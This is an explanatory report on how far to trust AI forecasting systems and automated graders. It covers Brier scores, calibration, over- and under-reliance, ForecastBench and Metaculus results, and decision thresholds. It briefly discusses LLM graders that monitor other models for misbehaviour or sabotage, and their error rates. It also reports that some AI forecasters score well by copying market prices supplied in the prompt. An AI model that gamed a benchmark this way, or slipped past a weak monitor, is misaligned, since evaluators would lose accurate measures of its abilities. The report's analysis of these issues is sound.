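# How far to trust automated forecasts and AI evaluation tools, and where human review belongs

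## Automated forecasts, automated assessments and what it means to trust them

Governments, companies and auditors now base decisions on two kinds of output from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An automated forecast is a probability or quantity that a statistical model or an AI system produces for a future event, without a human setting the number. An automated assessment is a machine's judgement about something that already exists, such as a document or another AI system's behaviour. Research on how far people should trust these outputs draws on weather forecasting, studies of pilots and plant operators who work with automation, and, more recently, experiments with AI advice.

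Suppose an analyst in a foreign ministry follows a country governed by a shaky coalition. She evaluates evidence and writes assessments for a minister, the decision-maker who acts on them and answers for what he does. An AI system gives a 70% probability that the coalition will fall before the end of the year, and the minister expects a briefing this afternoon. The analyst can pass on the 70%, change it to a number she finds more plausible, or hold it back until she has looked into it.

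An evaluator is testing an AI model before its release. She has run it through 1,000 simulated tasks, and an automated grader, which is a second language model, has flagged 30 of the transcripts for misbehaviour. She has to decide whether she can report a misbehaviour rate of 3%.

Cases similar to the analyst's already occur. For The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* (2026), the think-tank RAND used its new forecasting system to estimate the probability that Iran's regime would collapse or give way to another by the end of 2026. The system's estimate was 20%, higher than many experts would have given. Humans usually vet the inputs and outputs of forecasts for government agencies, but nobody had vetted them for this forecast. Mantic, a start-up that sells AI forecasts, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on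 AI to predict the future* (2026).

Specialists disagree about how much weight such numbers deserve. Early in 2026 Emerson Brooking, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, argued in the think-tank's *AI and the future* that a policymaker who asked a language model what would happen next would be very poorly served. In September AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and machines, as Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). These observations can both hold, because Brooking had in mind someone typing a question into a language model, while the best forecasting systems come from start-ups that add their own data and procedures. An analyst therefore needs to know how well her system does on her type of question, since a general opinion about "AI forecasting" is of little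 use to her.

### Checking a forecast and checking an assessment

Checking a forecast takes patience and a clear question. At the end of the year the coalition has either fallen or survived, and anyone can compare the 70% with what happened. The usual yardstick comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In its modern form the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

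Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Brier's own formula added the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.

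Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they thought, and a little algebra shows that he found one. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and states *f*, her expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster can't control the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when she states what she believes. If she believes 0.7, she expects a score of 0.21 for saying 0.7 and 0.30 for exaggerating to 1.0.

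Two qualities produce a good score. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: events to which a forecaster gives 70% happen 70% of the time. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain fell on only about half the occasions to which the forecasters had given 80% or more, so their high numbers were much too high. Resolution is the degree to which forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Brier's shorter example has ten occasions, with rain on three of them. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated over the ten, with no resolution at all, and would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts scored 0.095. (Statisticians can split the score into parts that measure the two qualities separately.)

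A single outcome is weak evidence about either quality. If the coalition survives, the 70% may still have been a good forecast, since well-calibrated forecasts of 70% miss three times in ten. Judging either quality requires many forecasts of comparable cases. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns in its online guide that pooling unlike cases can mask differences in performance. A system might have a good average because it was tested on hundreds of easy questions about elections, yet be close to useless on coups.

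Checking the evaluator's 3% takes judgement, because the transcripts already exist and no future event will show whether they contain misbehaviour. She needs reference labels, which are careful human judgements on a sample of the transcripts. Comparing the grader's verdicts with these labels gives her its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Without those two rates, the 3% is hard to interpret. Thirty flags in 1,000 runs could come from about 10 real cases if the grader catches all of them and also flags 2% of the harmless runs, or from 60 real cases if it misses half and raises no false alarms.

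Published research already relies on automated assessments. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) examines how many of 1,339 incidents in a public database involved people relying on AI without adequate checks. Three language models labelled the incidents, the authors counted only those on which all three agreed, and one author then validated the ratings. The validation matters most, since three models may well make the same mistakes, but one author's checks provide a fairly modest set of reference labels for a ten-year trend.

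Scoring a forecast still requires judgement, because someone has to decide whether the event happened. In late November 2026 the Islamic Republic was still in place under a new Supreme Leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, as ABP Live reported in *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026). If that remains so at the end of the year, RAND's 20% forecast will score 0.04; if the regime collapses by then, it will score 0.64. Yet President Trump had said months earlier that the killing of Iran's previous leaders in February had ushered in "regime change", according to The New York Times' *A new era and new leadership* (2026). A 20% forecast from January would have scored 0.64 by spring under his definition, but would still have been open if regime change required the Islamic Republic to end. Careful forecasters therefore write down what will count as the event before anyone states a probability.

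### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A system's track record is separate from how people regard and use it. Engineering psychologists had developed terms for the latter well before language models arrived. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Put simply, trust is how far the person expects the system to be right. Reliance is what the person then does with the output, whether they follow it, adjust it or set it aside.

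Lee and See place several steps between trusting a system and relying on it. Beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An analyst may trust a 70% forecast but leave it out of a briefing because she has no time to open the system beforehand, while a colleague who distrusts the forecast may pass it on because his office has nothing else to offer. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor guide to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

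Trustworthiness is the system's capability at the task. Lee and See plot trust against capability, with a diagonal line where the two match. Points above the line represent overtrust, where a person expects more than the system can deliver, and points below it represent distrust. Calibrating trust means moving a person towards the line, so that their trust matches the system's accuracy on the task at hand. This is easy to confuse with the calibration of a forecast, which means that its probabilities match observed frequencies. Users can ignore a system even when its forecasts are very well calibrated.

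Trust in a system should match its reliability on each kind of task as well as its average reliability. If a system forecasts elections well and coups poorly, an analyst who gives it the same moderate confidence on both trusts it about the right amount overall, but too little on elections and too much on coups. Lee and See want trust to follow such differences between functions, and also changes over time.

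People can base their trust in an automated system on its performance so far, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. For a forecasting system, performance means its record on resolved questions. For a grader, purpose can matter most. A grader built to catch rude replies may have a good record and still be unsuitable for catching sabotage.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

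The two failures of reliance are usually called misuse and disuse, after Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Disuse is failing to use automation that would have helped. According to Parasuraman and Riley, a common cause is false alarms, which become more frequent when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. They also used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it will affect people's performance.

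For advice that is either right or wrong, two questions are enough to sort the cases.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance (disuse) |
| **System is wrong** | Over-reliance (misuse) | Appropriate rejection |

People sometimes trust AI advice they should reject. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that participants overrode incorrect AI advice in only about 40% of trials.

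The table suits the evaluator, who can read a flagged transcript and decide whether the flag was correct. It suits the analyst less well, because a probability of 70% is neither right nor wrong on any one occasion. If she lowers it to 50% and the coalition survives, her forecast scores 0.25 and the machine's 0.49, so she appears to have improved the briefing. But if the system's 70% forecasts are well calibrated and she has no information of her own, the algebra above shows that a change of that size worsens her score by (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04 per forecast on average. It therefore takes many such changes to tell whether she under-relies on the system.

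The table also omits what the person would have concluded alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and compares the measures they use. About half count any acceptance of correct advice as appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues use a stricter measure, which covers only cases where the person and the machine initially disagreed. It counts how often people switched to correct advice and how often they kept their own correct answer when the advice was wrong. Cases of initial agreement are excluded because an analyst who accepts advice that matches their own answer hasn't shown they can tell good advice from bad. The stricter measure requires recording the person's answer before they see the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies did this, and a ministry could too. Most participants were lay people or crowd workers, so the findings may not carry over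 to professional analysts.

Accepting a wrong output and rejecting a correct one are not equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats over-reliance as the more serious error for community health workers. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, while one who accepts a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. That ranking depends on having a decent fallback, which a ministry that dismisses a correct warning of a coup may not have. For warnings, the ranking can reverse. According to the WMO guide, forecasters may deliberately over-predict a rare event, such as fog at an airport, when missing it is expensive.

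### What the recipients of machine output have to decide

People who work with automated forecasts and assessments have to decide how much to trust them, whether a human should review them before they reach the decision-maker, and how an auditor should use a machine's findings.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers often apply trust calibration where it does not fit. Calibration requires some way to judge whether the output is correct. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail who asks a decision tool for help. The tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no trees, and when a storm breaks, the hiker slips and injures his head. The advice was correct, but the path's length turned out not to matter.

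The objection is a good one for the minister, because he wants to know what to do about the country and a score can't settle that. It is weaker against the 70% itself, because a well-written forecast question has a definite answer. RAND's forecasting staff try to connect the two kinds of question by breaking a strategic problem, such as how to posture NATO forces in Poland, into smaller questions with dates and probabilities. Someone still has to judge whether the smaller questions together cover the original problem.

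Practitioners writing in The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* (2026) expect AI to narrow the distance between those who provide intelligence and those who act on it. An analyst kept between the AI and the decision-maker might catch a misread question or a stale source, but might also make a good forecast worse by adjusting it on a hunch. There is little direct evidence about how professional analysts perform in this role. In *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), a report from a US national laboratory, Dreslin and Baweja wrote that it was unclear how analysts engage with the uncertainty estimates that AI models produce. They proposed interviews to find out but had not yet held them.

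The auditor, who comes later in the chain, may have to give an opinion on the evaluator's 3%, which may be based on far more transcripts than she could read. She has to choose which transcripts to read herself and decide how much a machine's finding can count as evidence for a conclusion she has to sign.

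## How accurate AI forecasters are, and what their track records show

Before the analyst decides what to do with her 70% forecast, she can check how systems like hers have done on past questions, since several organisations now publish these records. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems forecast about as well as very good human forecasters, and it is not yet clear whether they do better. There is much less evidence about their accuracy on some of the questions ministries care about most, such as what would happen if they changed a policy.

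### From question to probability

Developers usually build an AI forecaster around a general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT or Claude. They add a scaffold, which *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes as a program that uses prompts and tools to lead the model through a long research process.

For example, the system from the company Cassi AI first breaks a question into sub-questions and writes search queries. For the analyst's coalition, the sub-questions might be when the budget vote is due and how often similar coalitions have fallen within a year. The system then retrieves recent material and filters out anything outdated or irrelevant. Several language models each produce a forecast from what remains, and another uses their reasoning to produce a single probability.

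Much simpler systems also work. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs its own bots, which search the news, run a prompt of about 30 lines through a language model five times, and combine the answers. In the prompt, Metaculus asks the model to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to a "no", and one that leads to a "yes". It also reminds the model that the world usually changes slowly.

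More elaborate systems have recently overtaken simple bots in Metaculus's bot tournament. The best simple bot came 2nd out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several research services in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question. Metaculus reports this description from the bot's maker but does not claim that any part of it explains the win.

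Combining forecasts helps because independent errors partly cancel, but adding weak forecasters eventually makes the combined forecast worse. In Metaculus's spring tournament, performance began to decline when more than about ten bots were combined.

The main advantage of AI forecasters is how much they can read. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He also says the systems can't open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability, and are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

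### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, the best-known comparison of AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. Every two weeks, FRI gives the AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions.

Half of the questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from public data series. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a coming month than its recent average. The other half are market questions, which FRI takes from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. (On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability.) One market question was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by the end of September 2025.

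The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and newer AI systems have answered different ones, so FRI adjusts everyone's Brier score for question difficulty. On market questions, it measures difficulty by the market's squared error, so a forecaster loses little for missing something the market also missed. On dataset questions, it uses all the scores to estimate each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so they compare the two only through other models that answered some of the same questions as each.

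GPT-4.5 was the best AI model on the leaderboard at the time, with an adjusted score of 0.101 against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The authors extended the trend in a straight line and expected AI to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

About four months ahead of that central estimate, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For each system, FRI tested the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally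 accurate, luck with the questions would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no identified AI system had done before. FRI considers this important because market questions often call for judgement about one-off events. On dataset questions, AI systems had matched the superforecasters in May, and 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary board by July. A system can appear on that board about ten days after submission, so those early rankings depend on very short-range questions.

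FRI qualified the claim, noting that the extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, that many of the intervals overlap substantially, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It promised a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, but the results do not seem to have appeared by early December.

### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus gives people and machines the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of comparing them on different questions. Its benchmark series dates back to 2024 and took the name FutureEval in February (Metaculus, 2026).

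In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, from Tesla's deliveries to the global temperature in March. Ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their records and clear explanations, answered 99 of these. They had three days per question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots. Metaculus formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so that luck on the shared questions could not help a bot onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

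The head-to-head score for a question is

100 × ln(*b* / *p*)

where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the outcome that happened. If the bots gave it 57% and the Pros 60%, the bots score about −5. Zero means equal accuracy. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, brought the series up to date on 1 December.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval or p-value |
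|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 (two-sided) |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did. A year later the difference was around 1% or less. The series has no figure for autumn 2025. The best individual forecasters were still human, but their lead had shrunk. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The results also depend heavily on which bots are selected, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

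AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup. Jeffrey Liang, who is based in Texas, built the winning system alone and says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. According to Hindustan Times, he beat four start-ups that had raised a combined total of more than $15 million. However, the entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the scoring rewarded those who stayed closest to the right answer for longest, which may favour bots because they can update their forecasts at any hour. Telling the Future compares such tournament successes to exhibition results because they lack the controls of a strict head-to-head contest.

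### Why "no significant difference" is weaker than "equal"

A test may find no significant difference only because it is too small to detect one. The spring interval in the table runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the data are consistent with the Pros being nearly five points better or the bots being about two points better. If scores varied as much from question to question, Metaculus would have needed about 830 shared questions, rather than 99, for the interval around a 1.25-point gap to exclude zero.

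The summer gap was smaller, at 0.26 points, but the estimate is probably less precise. If Wilson used an ordinary t-test, the p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and a confidence interval from roughly −6.5 to +6. The summer result is therefore no stronger evidence of equality than the spring result. Wilson found no significant change between the two seasons.

Showing that two forecasters are equally good requires deciding beforehand how large a difference would matter, then showing that the whole interval lies inside that margin. With a margin of five points, the spring bots would just pass. With a margin of two points they would fail, and the Pros would also fail a test of whether they were no more than two points worse than the bots. The same reasoning applies to FRI's p-values. A p-value of 0.14 is too high to reject equality, but it could easily arise if the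 superforecasters were slightly better.

The change since mid-2025 is large compared with the uncertainty, and users don't always need proof that an AI system matches professional forecasters. A ministry that can't afford ten professionals may be content with a system at most five points behind them.

### Good Judgment's objections

The sharpest reply to FRI came from Good Judgment, a company that sells its Superforecasters' forecasts. Its *Not So Fast*, published in July 2026, objects that FRI compared AI systems that keep improving with a human baseline from a single exercise in 2024. The superforecasters in that exercise worked largely alone and did little to update their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment has them discuss and revise their forecasts. *Not So Fast* cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals.

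FRI acknowledges that the baseline is old. The point about teamwork was strong in July, but FutureEval's results have since weakened it, because the Pros there work on current questions and discuss them, yet their lead over the bots has almost disappeared. Good Judgment's article cited Metaculus's report that Pros led the bots "by a large margin", which was true of the quarters published by then. However, the Pros are a different group from Good Judgment's forecasters, and three days per question is less time than a client team might spend over several months.

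Good Judgment also criticizes the questions. FRI's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. Both depend heavily on data a machine can look up. The company says its clients ask about novel geopolitical situations with little data. It says it has not found language models to be as good as its forecasters on those, though it admits its sample is small.

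Some superforecasters had raised similar doubts earlier in the year. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes respondents to an FRI survey, including one who pointed out that if FRI tests enough systems, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance. This is a reasonable concern about any single system at the top of the leaderboard. Chance is less likely to explain the results of 17 submissions, although they may share methods and underlying models, so the same luck could have helped several of them.

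Sellers of human forecasts and sellers of AI forecasts both have a financial interest in appearing accurate. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Metaculus runs the tournaments and also offers its Pro Forecasters for hire. The start-ups also advertise trading profits. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio there grew by 6% between June and September. These profits are relevant evidence, because a trader can profit consistently only by knowing something that the price does not already reflect. But traders who succeed are more likely to tell journalists about their results, and a few months of gains from one account could be luck.

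### Copying the market

A forecasting system can score well by copying an existing forecast. For each market question on ForecastBench's tournament board, FRI gives the AI systems the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation was half a percentage point. Because prediction markets are quite accurate, copying them made GPT-4.5 the best AI model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

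To interpret a score on these questions, readers need to know what a forecaster would score by copying the price given in the prompt. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates this from FRI's public data as of 11 August. Dominus is a pseudonym, but the code is public, so others can check the figures. On FRI's index, a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets about 50. Copying the price would score 70.9. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. FRI's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price, little better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it, slightly less than if they had copied it.

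Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market one at a time. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecaster median did significantly better. Luck alone could produce two such results, because about 90 of the entries could plausibly be no better or worse than the market, and about two of those would look better by chance. Dominus still takes these two entries seriously because FRI and Good Judgment had singled them out before the analysis. Tested individually, Cassi's system had an average squared error 0.022 lower than the market's (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), and the superforecaster median's was 0.0173 lower (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354).

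The headline that 442 entries did worse than "the price they were handed" is slightly overstated. The test scores forecasts relative to the market price on the day they were due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt and somewhat more accurate. Most entries still did poorly against the older price. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 (about 75%) scored no higher than an entry that just copied that price.

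A system whose forecast resembles the market price may have looked up the current price online or reached a similar number through its own research. Human forecasters use prices too. One superforecaster on ForecastBench wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Scores on the published index from different months are also not directly comparable, because FRI rescales the index as harder questions enter the pool. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August although their forecasts had not changed, so comparing a system's August score with the human score from April would be misleading.

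The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment reports that the AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and that it relied heavily on market-based trackers for the April 2026 meeting, according to the system's written reasoning. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

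Good Judgment also says that its superforecasters beat the market on the Fed's interest rate decisions. In September 2025 they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but this is weak evidence that the superforecasters are better, because a forecast of 92% would have had a squared error of only 0.0064, compared with zero for 100%. The Fed makes about eight of these decisions a year, so the whole test covers little more than a dozen.

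If an AI system copies its forecast from a market, the analyst may see both at 70% and think that two sources agree when she has only one. She should check whether the system looked at the market and, if possible, run it once with market sources blocked.

### How backtests leak

Live forecasting is slow, so developers also run backtests, in which they ask a system about past events while trying to hide the outcomes from it. Start-ups do this with snapshots of old data and can repeat the same questions as often as they like while adjusting the system.

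A forecasting system tested on past questions may have access to the outcomes. A language model whose training data extend beyond the event may have been trained on the outcome, and telling it to ignore what happened does not work reliably. Search can also reveal the outcome, because a news page dated before the event may include text added afterwards, or the search engine may have recorded the wrong date. If developers keep changing a system until it does well on one set of past questions, some of the improvement will be specific to that set and disappear on new ones.

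A small leak can change a comparison. In a backtest on ForecastBench questions, AIA Forecaster had a reported Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecaster median. Its developers measured leakage in 1.65% of search results. If leaked answers had reduced the error to zero on 3 in 100 questions, that would account for the whole difference of 0.003. The share of affected questions could be higher than 1.65%, because a system may read dozens of search results for each question. The developers also ran a live test on 64 markets, which they said was too few to separate their system from the market consensus.

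ForecastBench and FutureEval only use questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so models can't have learned the answers in training. The Financial Times's comparison was a backtest, but the newspaper controlled for what the model could have learned in training.

### Where the record stops

The questions in these tests are mostly of the form "will X happen by a certain date?", but a minister often wants to ask a conditional question, such as whether a coalition becomes more likely to fall if his government suspends its aid. FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully grasp what a conditional was. Specialists at FRI told Alexander (2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*) in November that they believed AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters on these questions,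 and that they expected a proper benchmark in a few months. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts to customers.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who has to choose a policy. Suppose donors tend to suspend aid when a coalition is already in trouble. Coalitions will then fall more often when aid stops, even if stopping it has no effect. A minister deciding whether to suspend aid needs a causal forecast, which compares the same country with and without the suspension.

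One way to get closer is to ask for the probability of every combination of circumstances and compare combinations that differ only in the aid decision. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. However, the quality of the comparison depends on the list of circumstances, and nobody can check it afterwards because only one combination occurs. FRI is therefore using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. It is uncertain how well the results will carry over to real governments, but they should at least show whether the systems can distinguish the two kinds of question.

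AI forecasters are also largely untested over long horizons. The Metaculus Cup runs for four months, and the FutureEval questions resolve within a season. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. No AI forecaster of the current kind has existed long enough to build a comparable record over several years. Even Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, which sells AI forecasts, thinks human judgement still has an edge on long-range questions.

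According to Alexander, the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the progress of AI itself every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. He counts this forecast among their failures. FRI's February survey may turn out to be another underestimate. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Five months later, FRI announced parity, which is short of a clear win but came much sooner than those dates suggest.

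### What to ask of a track record

A Brier score is hard to judge without knowing how often the predicted events happened. Suppose a vendor tells the ministry that its system scored 0.10 over 2,000 questions. That beats the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%, but if the events happened only 5% of the time, always saying 5% would have scored better still, at 0.0475. This is a realistic worry because on about half of ForecastBench's market questions the price is already within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. The analyst should therefore ask for the individual forecasts, with dates and outcomes, instead of an average.

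From the list she can pick out the questions that resemble hers, such as whether a government would fall. She may find thirty among the 2,000, which is too few for a precise estimate, but the system's record on those thirty may still be a better guide than its average over football results and share prices. The forecasts should also have been made about as far ahead as the one she needs. Accuracy a week before a confidence vote is weak evidence of accuracy eight months ahead, when nobody has scheduled a vote.

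She should then find out when the vendor made each forecast. If the vendor recorded the forecasts before the events, ideally on a platform it does not control, she can accept the score as reported. Otherwise the score comes from a backtest, and she should ask when the model's training data ended, how the vendor restricted the model's searches, and whether the vendor tuned the system on the same questions.

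Finally, she can compare the system with free alternatives. For every question that a public market also covered, she takes the market's price at the moment of the forecast, calculates the squared errors of the forecast and the price, and averages the difference across questions. If the system is no more accurate than the price, the ministry could have used the market instead. But many of the ministry's questions will have no market, and a system that only matches markets where they exist might still be useful where they don't, provided it did not get its accuracy from the prices. For those questions, she can compare the system with the historical frequency of similar events, or with her own estimate, written down before she opened the system.

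## What a calibrated probability allows a decision-maker to do

The analyst can use a list of past forecasts and outcomes to work out whether the minister can act on the system's next number as stated. That depends on the system's calibration and resolution, which the Brier score combines. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them.

### Taking the Brier score apart

Suppose a system has estimated, for 100 coalitions, the probability that each would fall within a year. It gave 50 of them a probability of 0.8, and 35 of those fell. It gave the other 50 a probability of 0.2, and 15 of those fell. Its Brier score is 0.22, which Murphy's formula divides into three parts:

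Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the derivation, which starts with all the forecasts that state the same probability *p*. If the event happens in a fraction *q* of those cases, the same algebra that showed why honest forecasts score best gives an average squared error of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for stating p when the true frequency is q, and its average over all forecasts is the reliability. The term q(1 − q) remains even if the forecaster states q exactly. The average of this term equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the average of (q − ȳ)², where the base rate ȳ is the event's frequency across all cases. Murphy called ȳ(1 − ȳ) the uncertainty and the average of (q − ȳ)² the resolution.

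In the example, 50 of the 100 coalitions fell, so ȳ is 0.5. Both groups of forecasts are off by 0.1, which gives a reliability of 0.01. The observed frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3 each lie 0.2 from the base rate, so the resolution is 0.04. The uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22.

The name "reliability" is misleading, because the term measures error and its best value is zero. Uncertainty depends only on the events and equals the score of someone who always forecasts the base rate. A forecaster therefore beats the base rate only if resolution exceeds reliability, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out.

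A reliability diagram plots stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. The points of a perfectly calibrated system lie on the diagonal. The example has two points, one above the diagonal at (0.2, 0.3) and one below it at (0.8, 0.7). An overconfident system produces this pattern because its probabilities are too close to 0 or 1. An underconfident system has the opposite pattern, with points below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right.

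A forecaster who gave every coalition a probability of 0.5 would have a single point, exactly on the diagonal. The resolution would be zero, as with the constant 30% in Brier's rain example, and these forecasts would give the minister no reason to treat one coalition differently from another.

A reliability diagram also can't show what information a system has left out of its forecasts. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes this point about any method that compresses evidence into one score. If a system could tell coalitions with a 10% risk from those with a 30% risk, but reported 20% for an equal number of each, its forecasts would still lie on the diagonal.

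### Acting when the probability exceeds cost divided by loss

Meteorologists have long used a simple model to turn a probability into a yes-or-no decision. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* explains it for users of forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The user can pay a cost *C* for protection against an event. An unprotected user loses *L* if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

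Suppose the ministry has a joint project with the coalition government, and a successor government would cancel it. The ministry would then lose 100 (in thousands of euros, say), and it can insure against this for 25. If the probability that the coalition falls is *p*, going without insurance costs 100*p* on average. Insurance costs 25 whatever happens, so the minister should buy it when *p* is above 0.25. In general, he should act when

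p > C / L

The threshold for acting depends on the ratio of the user's cost of protection to the loss it would prevent. Richardson lists published estimates of this ratio, including 0.125 for gritting winter roads and 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, so an orchardist may have good reason to act on a 6% chance of frost. A minister who waits until an event is more likely than not is using a threshold of 0.5, which is right only if the loss is twice the cost. He also needs a numerical forecast, because he can't tell whether "unlikely" is above or below a threshold such as 0.25.

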